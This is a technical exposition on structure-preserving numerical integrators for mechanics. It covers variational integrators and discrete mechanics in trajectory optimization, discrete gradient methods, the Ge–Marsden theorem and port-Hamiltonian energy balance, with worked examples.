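On a circular orbit of radius 1 and speed 1, with unit mass and h = 0.1, the angular momentum oscillates twice per orbit, by about 5 percent either side of its starting value. Here the changes cancel over time because the angular momentum minus hp_xp_y/m stays constant. A symplectic integrator that breaks a different symmetry is not guaranteed to have such a cancellation.

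The same mistake can be harder to notice when the positions are orientations. To interpolate between two orientations, a program needs a reference orientation from which to measure both. Leok and Shingel show that a fixed reference breaks the rotational symmetry, while using one of the step's own orientations preserves it. They also give a general repair, averaging L_d over all rotations, but it takes more computation.

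Kraus (2013), in *Variational Integrators in Plasma Physics*, simulated a charged particle in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. The particle's momentum around the ring stayed exactly constant. The error in its energy did not grow during the simulation.

Energy conservation corresponds to a symmetry in time. The exact laws stay the same under any shift in time, but a simulation with a fixed step can shift only by whole steps. The proof of momentum conservation needs a continuous symmetry, so it does not show that energy is conserved exactly. Like any other symplectic method, a variational integrator has a modified Hamiltonian, and its energy error is bounded under the same conditions.

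*LieIPM* (2026), which uses variational integrators to plan rigid-body motions, attributes the integrators' good energy behaviour to conservation of the Lagrangian. That explanation cannot be right as it stands, because the Lagrangian isn't conserved even in the exact motion of a spring, where it varies between plus and minus the total energy.

### Motors and damping

Motors and friction do not come from a potential energy, so the action alone cannot describe them. The Lagrange–d'Alembert principle adds the work that these forces would do during a small change δq of the path:

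δ∫ L dt + ∫ f·δq dt = 0.

The discrete version divides the force's effect over each step between its two ends. Ober-Blöbaum, Junge and Marsden (2008), in *Discrete Mechanics and Optimal Control*, write these parts as f_k⁻, acting on q_k, and f_k⁺, acting on q_{k+1}. Each is a force multiplied by a time, like an impulse. The equations become

D₂L_d(q_{k−1}, q_k) + D₁L_d(q_k, q_{k+1}) + f_{k−1}⁺ + f_k⁻ = 0.

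Repeating the Noether calculation with the extra terms gives the change in momentum over a run:

p_N·ξ(q_N) − p₀·ξ(q₀) = Σ [f_k⁻·ξ(q_k) + f_k⁺·ξ(q_{k+1})].

So the momentum changes by exactly the amount that the discrete forces supply. If the forces do not act in the direction of the symmetry, the momentum stays constant. For example, a motor between two parts of a floating satellite cannot change the satellite's total angular momentum.

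For a mass sliding against a drag of −cv, this guarantee gives the correct stopping distance, but the simulated motion may not be realistic. A real mass with initial momentum p₀ stops after travelling p₀/c. Splitting the drag equally between the ends of each step gives f⁻ = f⁺ = −(c/2)(q₁ − q₀). The total momentum lost is then c times the total displacement, so the simulated mass also stops after exactly p₀/c, at any step size h. But each displacement is (1 − ch/2m)/(1 + ch/2m) times the one before. With h = 4m/c, that factor is −1/3, so the mass first travels a third too far, then moves back and forth across the correct stopping point in shrinking steps, which no real sliding mass could do.

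The momentum balance also gives no information about energy, and the energy bound for symplectic methods does not apply to systems with motors or friction. Ober-Blöbaum and colleagues left open how the modified energy relates to the work the forces do.

### Planning a motion with the discrete equations

Trajectory optimization searches for a motion and the motor forces that produce it, in order to minimize a chosen objective. A common approach divides the motion into N steps, uses a general-purpose optimizer to solve for all the positions and forces, and imposes the laws of motion as equality constraints.

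Optimal control methods usually impose the equations of motion by collocation, which requires them to hold at chosen moments within each time step. In 2005, Junge, Marsden and Ober-Blöbaum introduced an alternative, discrete mechanics and optimal control (DMOC), which uses the forced discrete Euler–Lagrange equations as the constraints. DMOC brought the discrete calculus behind variational integrators back to optimal control, where it began in the 1960s.

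Their argument for DMOC is that when an optimizer minimises motor effort, its answer means little unless the simulated machine responds to that effort exactly as it should. If the integrator adds momentum, some of the simulated motion takes no motor effort.

DMOC also makes the problem smaller. Collocation treats positions and velocities, or positions and momenta, as separate unknowns. DMOC solves only for positions and computes the momenta afterwards from the formulas for p₀ and p₁. For a machine with n coordinates and the simplest discretization, this leaves (N + 1)n unknowns instead of 2(N + 1)n, not counting the motor forces. The number of equations of motion falls from 2Nn to (N − 1)n.

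#### Two comparisons with collocation

Ober-Blöbaum and colleagues compared DMOC with two versions of a second-order collocation method, one written in positions and momenta and the other in positions and velocities. All three methods used a midpoint approximation.

In the first test, a satellite with a weak continuous thruster moved from one circular orbit to another with eleven times the radius, using as little control effort as possible. The change in angular momentum matched the applied force to numerical accuracy in every step with DMOC and momentum-based collocation, but not with velocity-based collocation.

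Angular momentum in this problem is mr²ω, where r is the distance from the Earth and ω is the angular velocity. In the momentum version it is itself one of the variables, so the midpoint rule has no difficulty keeping track of it. In the velocity version, the rule has to preserve a product of three variables, and it fails. With the thruster off, one step multiplies the angular momentum by

[(1 + δ)/(1 − δ)]² × (1 − 2δ)/(1 + 2δ), where δ = (r₁ − r₀)/(r₁ + r₀).

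For small δ, this is about 1 − 4δ³. If a coasting satellite's radius grew elevenfold in ten steps, by the same factor each step, the satellite would lose about 7 percent of its angular momentum. As it moved back inward, it would gain angular momentum that no thruster supplied. The error falls quickly with smaller steps, which is why all three methods converged at the same second-order rate.

The second test was to swing a two-link arm from hanging down to upright in one unit of time, with the least motor torque. Again, the velocity version balanced momentum less accurately. But its plan used about as little torque as the others, so better momentum balance did not reduce the torque needed on this problem.

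| Test | Unknowns per moment, DMOC | Unknowns per moment, collocation | Reduction in solver iterations with DMOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit transfer | 2 positions, 1 force | 4 state variables, 1 force | about 1.7 times |
| Two-link arm | 2 positions, 2 torques | 4 state variables, 2 torques | about 1.5 times |

DMOC and momentum-based collocation gave numerically identical solutions, since both amount to the implicit midpoint rule. The conservation property therefore comes from the discretization, and ordinary midpoint collocation has it too when formulated in momenta. In these tests, DMOC's advantage over momentum-based collocation was a smaller optimization problem. The evidence for that advantage is iteration counts on two systems with two coordinates each. The optimizer found only local optima, and in almost all of the examples different initial guesses could lead to different solutions.

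#### What the optimizer inherits

To improve a plan, many optimizers use adjoint variables, which measure how the final value of the objective responds to a small change in the state at each moment. These variables obey their own equations, which are solved backwards in time. An integrator that is accurate for the motion can be less accurate for the adjoints. But Ober-Blöbaum and colleagues proved that if all the weights in DMOC's integration formula are positive, the adjoints follow a symplectic scheme with the same order of accuracy as the scheme for the motion.

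They also proved that the discrete plan converges to a true optimal plan as h shrinks. The proof assumes smooth problem functions and a well-behaved optimum, and it doesn't cover motor limits or obstacles along the path.

*Discrete Variational Optimal Control* (Jiménez, Kobilarov and Martín de Diego, 2012) turns the optimal control problem itself into a discrete variational problem. If every coordinate has its own motor, the positions and momenta at the ends of a step determine the motor forces. The cost of the step is then a function of those positions and momenta, and it can serve as a discrete Lagrangian for a larger system. The discrete Euler–Lagrange equations of that system are the conditions for an optimal plan, so the whole plan has the symplectic and momentum properties of a variational integrator. For machines with fewer motors than coordinates, the method adds constraints. Jiménez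 and colleagues applied it to an underwater vehicle. *Variational integrators for a new Lagrangian approach to control affine systems* (2025) takes a Lagrangian approach to optimal control for systems in which the controls enter linearly.

### Plans that include contact

A walking robot's equations change whenever a foot lands or lifts. One way to plan its motion is to fix the order of the contacts in advance, but a good order may be hard to guess. Contact-implicit optimization makes the contact forces unknowns as well. For a foot at height φ above the ground and a contact force λ, it requires

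φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and φλ = 0.

The foot cannot go below the ground, the ground cannot pull on the foot, and a contact force can act only when the two touch. The optimizer can then choose when each contact begins and ends. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), however, the problem still switches between distinct modes. Smoothing the contact makes local optimization easier but represents impacts less accurately.

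Early methods of this type used first-order integrators, whose error falls only in proportion to the step size. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as many steps with a first-order integrator, compared with about 10 times as many with a second-order one, and every step adds unknowns to the optimization.

*Variational Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization*, by Manchester and Kuindersma, uses discrete mechanics to extend Stewart and Trinkle's standard first-order contact method to higher order. The longer journal version, *Contact-implicit trajectory optimization using variational integrators* (Manchester, Doshi and colleagues, 2019), derives a second-order method and tests it on simulated robots, including a quadruped and a biped with fewer motors than joints. Manchester and colleagues also planned gaits for a complex four-legged microrobot, ran them on the physical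 machine, and reported several improvements in performance. A hardware test is stronger evidence than a comparison between simulations, but it does not separate the effect of exact momentum conservation from that of higher accuracy.

Going beyond second order is difficult because high-order formulas rely on smooth motion, and a contact that begins partway through a step interrupts it. *Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization using Orthogonal Collocation* (2018) addresses this by approximating an event-driven simulation, in which steps end when the contacts change. It gains accuracy from high-order collocation and does not use a variational integrator. Other work derives the collisions themselves from the action.

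### Fast enough for a robot with many joints

For a robot described by its joint angles, the discrete Euler–Lagrange equations are usually implicit and connect all the joints. A general solver works with an n × n matrix for n joints, and the number of operations is proportional to n³, so doubling the number of joints multiplies it by eight.

*A Linear-Time Variational Integrator for Multibody Systems* (2016) reduced the computation time so that it grows in proportion to n. Its method uses a discrete equation for each body instead of one set for the whole robot, so the calculation can pass velocities and forces along the chain of links, as the standard fast algorithms for robot dynamics do. Its quasi-Newton solver repeatedly improves a guess without computing the full matrix of derivatives. Linear scaling makes large robots feasible, but each iteration still takes more computation than an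 explicit update, so a variational step takes longer than a semi-implicit one.

*Efficient Computation of Higher-Order Variational Integrators in Robotic Simulation and Trajectory Optimization* (2019) extends linear-time computation to higher-order methods. *Linear-Time Variational Integrators in Maximal Coordinates* (2020) gives every body its own position and orientation and treats the joints as constraints. This formulation uses many more variables, but each equation involves only a body and its neighbours. The Dojo physics engine also combines maximal coordinates with a variational integrator.

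Planning and feedback control need derivatives of each step as well as the step itself. Schultz, Johnson and Murphey (2015), in *Trajectory Optimization in Discrete Mechanics*, describe how to linearize the discrete equations and use them for state estimation and trajectory optimization. Their open-source software, trep, implements these techniques for connected rigid bodies.

Recent work applies the same construction to bodies that are harder to describe. LieIPM uses discrete equations for rotating bodies as constraints in a trajectory optimizer, and *Variational integrators for time-dependent Lagrangian systems on Lie groups* (2026) treats rotations and similar motions when the Lagrangian changes with time. *A General Lie-Group Framework for Continuum Soft Robot Modeling* (Xun, Rosa and colleagues, 2025) models soft robots as rods that can bend, twist, stretch and shear.

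*Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics* (2025) couples a robot to a simulated fluid. The discrete Euler–Lagrange equations use positions at the ends of each step, but the fluid model uses velocities, which do not refer to the same moments as the positions. To resolve this mismatch, the paper reformulates the variational integrator so that its state includes both positions and velocities, which lets the robot and the fluid share one time-stepping scheme.

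## Exact energy conservation and what it rules out

Under a symplectic integrator, the true energy still fluctuates, because the integrator conserves a slightly different energy function. A discrete gradient method conserves the true energy exactly, at any step size for which the program can solve the step's equations. It is generally not symplectic, because a theorem from 1988 shows that, for most systems, a fixed-step method with both properties would have to follow the exact trajectories.

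### The discrete gradient

Let y be the vector of all positions and momenta. Hamilton's equations are then y′ = J∇H(y), where J is the matrix from the symplectic condition. By the chain rule, the energy H changes at the rate ∇H·J∇H. This rate is zero because J is antisymmetric, so v·Jv = 0 for every vector v.

The chain rule fails for a finite step. If a program evaluates ∇H at the start of the step or at the midpoint, ∇H·(y₁ − y₀) generally differs from the change in energy. A discrete gradient is a replacement for ∇H that removes this discrepancy. It is a continuous function ∇̄H(y₀, y₁) of two states that satisfies two conditions:

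∇̄H(y₀, y₁)·(y₁ − y₀) = H(y₁) − H(y₀) and ∇̄H(y, y) = ∇H(y).

The integrator is y₁ = y₀ + hJ∇̄H(y₀, y₁), and the proof that it conserves energy takes two lines:

H(y₁) − H(y₀) = ∇̄H·(y₁ − y₀)
= h ∇̄H·J∇̄H = 0.

The proof does not require h to be small or the energy to be separable. A discrete gradient method would therefore remove the energy gain of the crank with changing inertia. With damping or motors, a similar calculation gives an exact energy balance instead of a constant energy.

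The first condition determines only the component of ∇̄H along the displacement d = y₁ − y₀, so many discrete gradients exist. Three are in common use. We write ȳ for the midpoint (y₀ + y₁)/2.

Gonzalez's formula takes the ordinary gradient at the midpoint and corrects its component along d:

∇̄H = ∇H(ȳ) + [H(y₁) − H(y₀) − ∇H(ȳ)·d] d/|d|².

The average vector field (AVF) method averages the gradient over the straight line between the two states:

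∇̄H = ∫₀¹ ∇H(y₀ + sd) ds.

This satisfies the first condition because ∇H(y₀ + sd)·d is the rate at which H changes with s.

Itoh and Abe's formula changes one coordinate at a time and divides each energy change by the change in that coordinate. For two coordinates a and b, its components are

[H(a₁, b₀) − H(a₀, b₀)]/(a₁ − a₀) and [H(a₁, b₁) − H(a₁, b₀)]/(b₁ − b₀).

Multiplying each by its coordinate change and adding gives the total energy change.

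Swapping the two states doesn't change the result of the Gonzalez and AVF formulas, and this symmetry makes them second-order accurate. The Itoh–Abe formula requires no derivatives. According to *Order theory for discrete gradient methods* (2020), it is only first-order, but a symmetrized version is second-order. Gonzalez's formula subtracts nearly equal numbers, and according to *Structure-Preserving Nonstandard Finite Difference Methods for Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2026), it can lose digits when the two states differ by about the square root of the machine precision, roughly 10⁻⁸ in double-precision arithmetic.

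### One step of a quartic oscillator

A unit mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches has the energy H = p²/2 + q⁴/4. With a single position, the first condition leaves no choice about the force. It must be minus the potential difference divided by the displacement:

−(q₁⁴ − q₀⁴)/[4(q₁ − q₀)] = −(q₁ + q₀)(q₁² + q₀²)/4.

The second form avoids dividing by a small number. The same treatment of the kinetic energy gives the average momentum, so the step is

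q₁ = q₀ + (h/2)(p₀ + p₁) and p₁ = p₀ − (h/4)(q₁ + q₀)(q₁² + q₀²).

Release the mass from rest at q = 1 and take a large step, h = 0.5. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves one equation for the new position:

q₁ = 1 − (q₁ + 1)(q₁² + 1)/32.

Its solution is q₁ = 0.8936, which gives p₁ = −0.4257. The kinetic energy is 0.0906 and the potential energy is 0.1594, which add up to the starting value of 0.2500. For the same step, Störmer–Verlet loses 6.5 percent of the energy and the implicit midpoint rule loses 0.1 percent.

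The true mass is at q = 0.8823 after this time. Störmer–Verlet gives 0.8750, which is closer than the discrete gradient method's position, although its momentum is further off. The discrete gradient method gives a state that the true motion passed through at t = 0.474, so its energy is exact but it lags the true motion by about 5 percent.

Differentiating the two equations shows that the step also enlarges the area of a small patch of states around this starting point in the (q, p) plane by about 1.1 percent. Steps that move the mass back outwards shrink such patches, but a single step is symplectic only if the mass starts and ends equally far from the centre.

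### Conserving momentum as well

Engineers who simulate elastic structures wanted integrators that conserve both energy and momentum exactly. The implicit midpoint rule conserves momentum, but it can compute a false force when a part rotates. If an unstretched rod turns 90 degrees in one step, the average of its end-to-end vectors before and after the step is 71 percent as long as the rod. The rule therefore computes a strong compression, even though the rod is not compressed in either state.

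Juan Simo and his collaborators avoided this by averaging the stresses at the two ends of the step instead of computing the stress at the average position. If the stress is k times the strain e, the elastic energy is ke²/2, and

k(e₁² − e₀²)/2 = k[(e₀ + e₁)/2](e₁ − e₀).

The work done by the averaged stress therefore exactly equals the change in elastic energy. The rotating rod has zero strain at both ends, so no false force acts on it. *A new conservative/dissipative time integration scheme* (2019) describes how researchers applied this idea to shells, rods, contact and multibody systems. The formula requires stress to be proportional to strain, a restriction that discrete gradients removed.

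For two bodies whose potential energy V depends only on the distance between them, LaBudde and Greenspan had already found a suitable force. Let R be the vector from the first body to the second, and r its length. The force on the second body is

−[(V(r₁) − V(r₀))/(r₁ − r₀)] (R₀ + R₁)/(r₀ + r₁),

and the first body receives the opposite force. Multiplying the bracket by the change in distance gives the exact change in potential energy. The forces are equal and opposite, so total momentum stays constant. They also point along the average separation, so they exert no net torque about the average positions of the bodies, and total angular momentum stays constant too.

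A discrete gradient does not automatically have these properties. Suppose two bodies vibrate while drifting together, and a program applies Gonzalez's formula to all their coordinates at once. The correction points along the full displacement, which includes the shared drift, so it pushes both bodies along their line of travel and changes the total momentum even though no outside force acts. A program can avoid this by building the discrete gradient from quantities that drifting and turning leave unchanged, such as distances.

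Grimm, Kliesch and Quispel (2022), in *Discrete gradients in short-range molecular dynamics simulations*, extended this remedy to the standard short-range forces in molecules. They wrote the angle between two bonds in terms of three distances and the twist of a four-atom chain in terms of six, and proved that the resulting methods conserve energy, momentum and angular momentum. In a simulation of two butane molecules over 2,000 steps, the energy stayed constant up to rounding error, while the energies from Störmer–Verlet and the implicit midpoint rule moved away from the starting value. However, with symmetric discrete gradients, the trajectory error fell at the same second-order rate as with the other two methods as the time step shrank. The run was too short to compare long-term behaviour.

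### The Ge–Marsden theorem

None of these methods is symplectic in general. Ge Zhong and Jerrold Marsden, whose paper *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988) constructs integrators that preserve momentum and a generalized symplectic structure, showed why the two goals conflict. Their theorem has four hypotheses:

- The integrator applies the same smooth map at every step, with a fixed h.
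- The map is symplectic.
- The map conserves H exactly.
- The system has no conserved quantities other than H and functions of H.

Under these conditions, the integrator must follow the exact trajectories, and its only possible error is in how fast it moves along them.

The argument uses the integrator's modified Hamiltonian, H̃. The rate at which H changes along the motion generated by H̃ is the Poisson bracket,

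{H, H̃} = Σ (∂H/∂qᵢ · ∂H̃/∂pᵢ − ∂H/∂pᵢ · ∂H̃/∂qᵢ).

The integrator conserves H, so this bracket is zero. Exchanging H and H̃ only reverses the bracket's sign, so the true motion also conserves H̃. The fourth hypothesis then implies that H̃ is a function of H, say H̃ = φ(H). Hamilton's equations for φ(H) are those for H multiplied by φ′(H), which is constant along each trajectory, so the two motions follow the same paths at different speeds.

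Bowman (2012), in *Structure-Preserving Discretizations of Initial-Value Problems*, gives a similar short proof but leaves out the fourth hypothesis. With one position and one momentum, that hypothesis holds wherever the state is not at rest. The proof needs it for larger systems because it can fail there. For two uncoupled oscillators with energies H₁ and H₂, the function H₁ + 2H₂ has zero bracket with the total energy H₁ + H₂ but is not a function of it.

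The argument also treats H̃ as an exact function, although its series usually diverges. Chartier, Faou and Murua (2006), in *An algebraic approach to invariant preserving integators*, avoided convergence questions by working with the series term by term. They considered methods whose step can be written as a series in powers of h, with coefficients that combine derivatives of the equations of motion. This class includes all Runge–Kutta methods. If such a method is symplectic and conserves energy for every Hamiltonian system, its series is that of the exact motion with rescaled time.

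#### One position and one momentum

The theorem makes an integrator with exact paths seem too much to ask for, but does not prove it impossible. Many systems with one degree of freedom have easily described paths, so a general method for them might still exist. Tupper (2007), in *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators*, ruled this out for practical methods. He called an integrator "computationally reasonable" if each step depends on the values of H and its derivatives at only finitely many points. The definition covers explicit methods, implicit Runge–Kutta methods, and methods that project the state back onto the right energy after each step. It excludes AVF with an exact integral but includes programs that estimate the integral from sampled points.

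Tupper's proof begins with a free particle moving at speed 1. An integrator that conserves energy and area must shift every point on this path by the same amount of time, ch, because a shift that varied along the path would stretch or compress areas. Tupper then takes two distant starting points. From each, the integrator samples H at only finitely many places, so a small bump can be added to the potential just ahead of the second point where every sample misses it.

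The integrator's output at the two starting points does not change, because none of the samples has changed. At the first point, the time shift is therefore still ch. At the second point, the integrator still moves the particle a distance ch, but a real particle slows down on the bump and covers less distance in that time. These two results contradict each other, so the integrator cannot conserve both energy and area for the system with the bump, however small the bump is.

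In larger systems, preserving volume in phase space is a weaker requirement than being symplectic. Tupper's result ruled out a single scheme that conserves energy and volume in every Hamiltonian system of every size. It left open whether a scheme could do so for a particular number of coordinates above one, except for schemes that meet a further condition, such as leaving unchanged any variables that do not appear in H.

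### Ways around the theorem

The simplest exceptions are systems with extra conserved quantities. For any set of linear springs, the implicit midpoint rule is symplectic and conserves energy exactly, but with two uncoupled springs it can follow the wrong path. If their angular frequencies are 1 and 3 and h = 0.5, the rule advances their phases by 0.490 and 1.287 radians per step, a ratio of 2.63 instead of 3. As a result, the computed motion does not repeat after one slow oscillation, as the true motion does.

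Another exception is to let the step size vary. Chen, Guo and Wu (2001), in *Total Variation and Variational Symplectic-Energy-Momentum integrators*, trace this idea to T. D. Lee, who treated time itself as a variable of discrete mechanics in the 1980s. Kane, Marsden and Ortiz developed it in *Symplectic-energy-momentum preserving variational integrators*. Their method makes the discrete action stationary with respect to the times t_k as well as the positions q_k. The extra equation requires −∂L_d/∂h to have the same value in successive steps. For the midpoint discrete Lagrangian, this quantity is

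(m/2)[(q₁ − q₀)/h]² + U((q₀ + q₁)/2),

which is a discrete version of the energy. The program solves for the next position and the next step size together. The theorem does not apply because h is no longer fixed, and the method is symplectic in a larger space that includes time and energy. What it conserves exactly is the discrete energy, not H evaluated at the computed positions and momenta.

The equation for the step size h can fail to determine it. A free particle has the same discrete energy whatever the step size, so any h satisfies the equation. Solving for h can therefore become difficult where the forces are weak. *Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* (2018) describes earlier work by Shibberu on when the equations have well-behaved solutions and how to regularize them.

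A change of variables can combine the properties in a weaker sense. Two integrators Φ and Ψ are conjugate if Φ = χ⁻¹Ψχ for some change of variables χ. Over n steps, the intermediate changes cancel and leave Φⁿ = χ⁻¹Ψⁿχ, so the methods differ only by one conversion at the start and one at the end. Chartier and colleagues proved that every symplectic method in their class is formally conjugate to one that conserves H exactly.

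Symplectic Euler on the unit oscillator is an example. It conserves p² + q² − hpq. With the new variables

P = p − hq/2 and Q = q√(1 − h²/4),

that quantity is exactly P² + Q², twice the oscillator's energy. In these variables the method moves around a perfect circle. The energy error in the original variables is bounded because it comes entirely from the conversion between the two sets. In general, the change of variables is a power series in h that may not converge, so the result does not turn symplectic Euler into an exact energy-conserving method for every system.

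Some mechanical systems are not symplectic. A wheel that rolls without slipping, for example, has a constraint on its velocity that can't be rewritten as a constraint on its position. In *Momentum and Energy Preserving Integrators for Nonholonomic Dynamics*, Ferraro, Iglesias and Martín de Diego (2007) built a fixed-step method for such systems. At each step, the method reverses the component of momentum that the constraint forbids, as in an elastic bounce. They proved that it conserves energy for certain highly symmetric systems. The momentum satisfies the constraint only when its values before and after each reversal are averaged.

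### What exact energy does not control

Conserving energy exactly removes only one of the many dimensions of phase space. A method can still move incorrectly through the others, as the implicit midpoint rule did when it fell behind the true motion of a single spring.

The lag is much larger for stiff springs. Mönch, Marheineke and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-Consistent Splitting and Decomposition Approaches for Coupled Port-Hamiltonian ODEs* that Gonzalez's method becomes the implicit midpoint rule when the energy is quadratic in the state. One step then advances a spring of angular frequency ω by 2 arctan(hω/2) radians, which is always less than half a turn. At hω = 10, the computed spring oscillates at 27 percent of its true frequency, with no energy error. Störmer–Verlet would blow up at that step size, so exact conservation protects the simulation here. It does not protect point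 masses under gravity in the same way, because they can still come arbitrarily close to each other.

An explicit method in Bowman's lectures shows a more extreme failure. Three interacting waves have amplitudes x₁, x₂ and x₃, which obey

x₁′ = M₁x₂x₃, x₂′ = M₂x₃x₁ and x₃′ = M₃x₁x₂, with M₁ + M₂ + M₃ = 0.

The energy of the three waves is half the sum of their squared amplitudes. Bowman's conservative Euler method updates the squares, adding 2hxₖxₖ′ to each xₖ². These additions sum to zero, so the method conserves energy exactly, and the program has no equation to solve. But if x₁ starts at zero, the addition to x₁² is also zero, and x₁ stays there. The other two amplitudes then stay constant too, so the computed energy is exactly right but the solution is wrong, because the true x₁ starts to grow at once. Bowman's second-order version avoids this by taking an ordinary Euler step first. If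 the step is too large, both versions can require the square root of a negative number, and the program must then shorten the step or use another method.

| Method | Energy | Momentum and angular momentum | Symplectic | Equations to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Störmer–Verlet, separable energy | bounded error under the earlier conditions | exact for pairwise forces | yes | none |
| Implicit midpoint | exact for linear springs, otherwise approximate | exact for pairwise forces | yes | new state |
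| General discrete gradient | exact | depends on the formula | generally no | new state |
| Distance-based energy–momentum method | exact | exact | generally no | new state |
| Variable-step variational method | discrete energy exact | exact if L_d has the symmetry | in the larger space | new positions and step size |

### The cost of solving each step

For particles with masses M and momenta p₀, a discrete gradient step reduces to one set of equations for the new positions:

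q₁ = q₀ + hM⁻¹p₀ − (h²/2)M⁻¹∇̄V(q₀, q₁).

The unknown q₁ appears inside the force, so the program must guess it and improve the guess. Newton's method does this by solving a system of linear equations at every iteration, with 300 unknowns for 100 atoms. Grimm and colleagues solved these systems with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only matrix-vector products, each taking about as much work as one force calculation. A step may need several products for each of several Newton iterations, while a Störmer–Verlet step needs only one force calculation. Energy is conserved only as accurately as the program solves for q₁.

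The choice of formula affects how much computation is needed. When the kinetic energy is a sum over separate coordinates, the Itoh–Abe method can solve for one coordinate at a time. AVF requires an integral, but for a quartic potential Simpson's rule gives it exactly from three gradient evaluations.

Large steps can also give the equations more than one solution. The equation for the quartic oscillator has exactly one solution at every step size, because its right-hand side falls as q₁ rises. But for a unit mass starting at rest at q = 0, the top of the hill between two valleys in the potential q⁴/4 − q²/2, the equations have three solutions when h = 4: the mass stays at q = 0, or it moves to q = 1.22 or q = −1.22. The true mass would stay at q = 0, but all three solutions have exactly the right energy, so a program can't pick the correct one by checking the energy.

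Recent work tries to get more accuracy from each solve or to make the solve easier. *Fourth-Order Energy-Consistent Average Vector Field Discrete Gradient Methods for Dissipative Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) reports that its fourth-order methods need more computation per step than the standard second-order method but are more efficient across the tested range of accuracies. *A Unified Discrete Gradient-SAV Framework for Structure-Preserving Integration* (2026) splits the energy into two parts and applies a discrete gradient to only one. An auxiliary variable tracks the other, which can reduce the computation per update, but the method then conserves a modified energy instead of the original one.

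## Outside power, friction and heat

A robot's motors supply energy and friction removes it, so in a correct simulation the stored energy changes by exactly the amount supplied minus the amount lost. Discrete gradients can guarantee this balance at every step. The balance is easiest to state for a port-Hamiltonian model, which describes separately how a system stores energy, routes it between its parts, loses it and exchanges it with the outside.

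### The port-Hamiltonian model

Let x be the vector of all positions and momenta, and H(x) the stored energy. The model is

ẋ = (J − R)∇H + Bu and y = Bᵀ∇H.

The matrix J is antisymmetric and transfers energy within the system, for example between a spring and a mass. The matrix R describes losses such as friction. It is symmetric, and v·Rv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The inputs u are quantities such as motor forces, and B determines which variables each input acts on. Each output in y is paired with an input so that their product is a power, such as force times velocity or voltage times current. Each pair is called a port.

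By the chain rule, the stored energy changes at the rate

dH/dt = ∇H·J∇H − ∇H·R∇H + ∇H·Bu.

The first term is zero because J is antisymmetric, and the last is y·u by the definition of y. Therefore

dH/dt = y·u − ∇H·R∇H ≤ y·u.

This is the power balance. If H also has a lowest possible value, the system is passive, which means it never gives out more energy than it had stored plus what it was supplied.

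### The same balance for a finite step

A discrete gradient ∇̄H reproduces the chain rule across a whole step, so it can replace ∇H in both equations:

x₁ = x₀ + h[(J − R)∇̄H + Bu] and y = Bᵀ∇̄H.

The program may evaluate J, R and B at the midpoint, or anywhere else that keeps J antisymmetric and R free of negative losses. The proof then repeats the continuous one:

H(x₁) − H(x₀) = ∇̄H·(x₁ − x₀)
= h y·u − h ∇̄H·R∇̄H.

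Over each step, the change in stored energy equals the energy supplied minus a loss that is never negative. Adding up the steps gives the same balance for a whole run, so the simulated system is passive too. The proof holds for any step size h, provided the program solves the step's equations.

#### A motor pushing a damped oscillator

A unit mass on a unit spring is subject to a friction force −γp and a motor force u. Its stored energy is H = (q² + p²)/2. The motor's output is the velocity, which equals p because the mass is 1, so the power balance is dH/dt = pu − γp².

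The energy is quadratic, so the discrete gradient is the ordinary gradient at the midpoint. Writing q̄ and p̄ for the averages over the step, the integrator is

q₁ = q₀ + hp̄ and p₁ = p₀ + h(u − q̄ − γp̄).

Suppose the mass starts at rest at q = 0, the motor pushes with u = 1, the friction coefficient is γ = 0.2 and the step is large, h = 0.5. Solving the two equations gives q₁ = 0.1124 and p₁ = 0.4494. The table compares the resulting energies with those of the exact motion and the two explicit Euler rules, with work calculated as force times distance moved.

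| Method | Work done by motor | Loss to friction | Stored energy | Unexplained energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | 0.11845 | 0.00736 | 0.11109 | 0 |
| Discrete gradient | 0.11236 | 0.00505 | 0.10731 | 0 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.25000 | 0 | 0.15625 | −0.09375 |
| Explicit Euler | 0 | 0 | 0.12500 | +0.12500 |

With explicit Euler, the mass gains speed before it has moved, so it has kinetic energy although the motor has done no work. The discrete gradient method accounts for all the energy, but the individual amounts are still approximate, with the motor's work 5 percent too low and the friction loss 31 percent too low.

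If the motor keeps pushing, the mass settles at q = 1. By then the motor has done 1 unit of work. The spring stores half of it, and friction has removed the other half. The discrete gradient method gives these totals at any step size because the motor's work adds up to the force times the total distance.

#### Too little loss under heavy damping

Even with an exact energy balance, simulated friction can remove energy too slowly. With large steps, a sliding mass with no spring or motor keeps reversing direction, as it did under the variational integrator. At γh = 20, each step multiplies the mass's velocity by −0.82, leaving it with 67 percent of its energy after a step in which a real mass would almost stop.

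*Structure-Preserving Nonstandard Finite Difference Methods for Port-Hamiltonian Systems* shows how to correct the error while keeping the balance. The proof holds for any positive number in place of h, so the program can use φ(h) = (2/γ)tanh(γh/2), which makes the velocity factor exactly e^(−γh). For an undamped spring of frequency ω, the corresponding choice is (2/ω)tan(ωh/2), which removes the lag in its oscillation as long as the program takes more than two steps per cycle. A single number can match only one rate, so simulating a machine with many different rates requires a matrix or leaves errors in most of them.

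### Why collocation needs quadratic energy

Collocation, which trajectory optimizers often use, can also produce a discrete energy balance. It represents the motion during each step by a polynomial of degree s and imposes the equations of motion at s moments in the step. In *Discrete-time port-Hamiltonian systems*, Kotyczka and Lefèvre (2018) used collocation to define the energy that flows through the ports during a step, then examined when it equals the change in stored energy.

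For a quadratic energy, the two agree if the moments are the Gauss–Legendre points, the sampling points of the most accurate s-point formula for an integral. The state x has degree s in time, and so does ∇H, because it is linear in x. The velocity ẋ has degree s − 1, so the rate of energy change, ∇H·ẋ, has degree 2s − 1, the highest degree that the s-point Gauss formula integrates exactly. The equations of motion hold at each sampling point, so ∇H·ẋ equals the supplied power minus the loss there. Adding these values with the formula's positive weights gives the exact change in energy.

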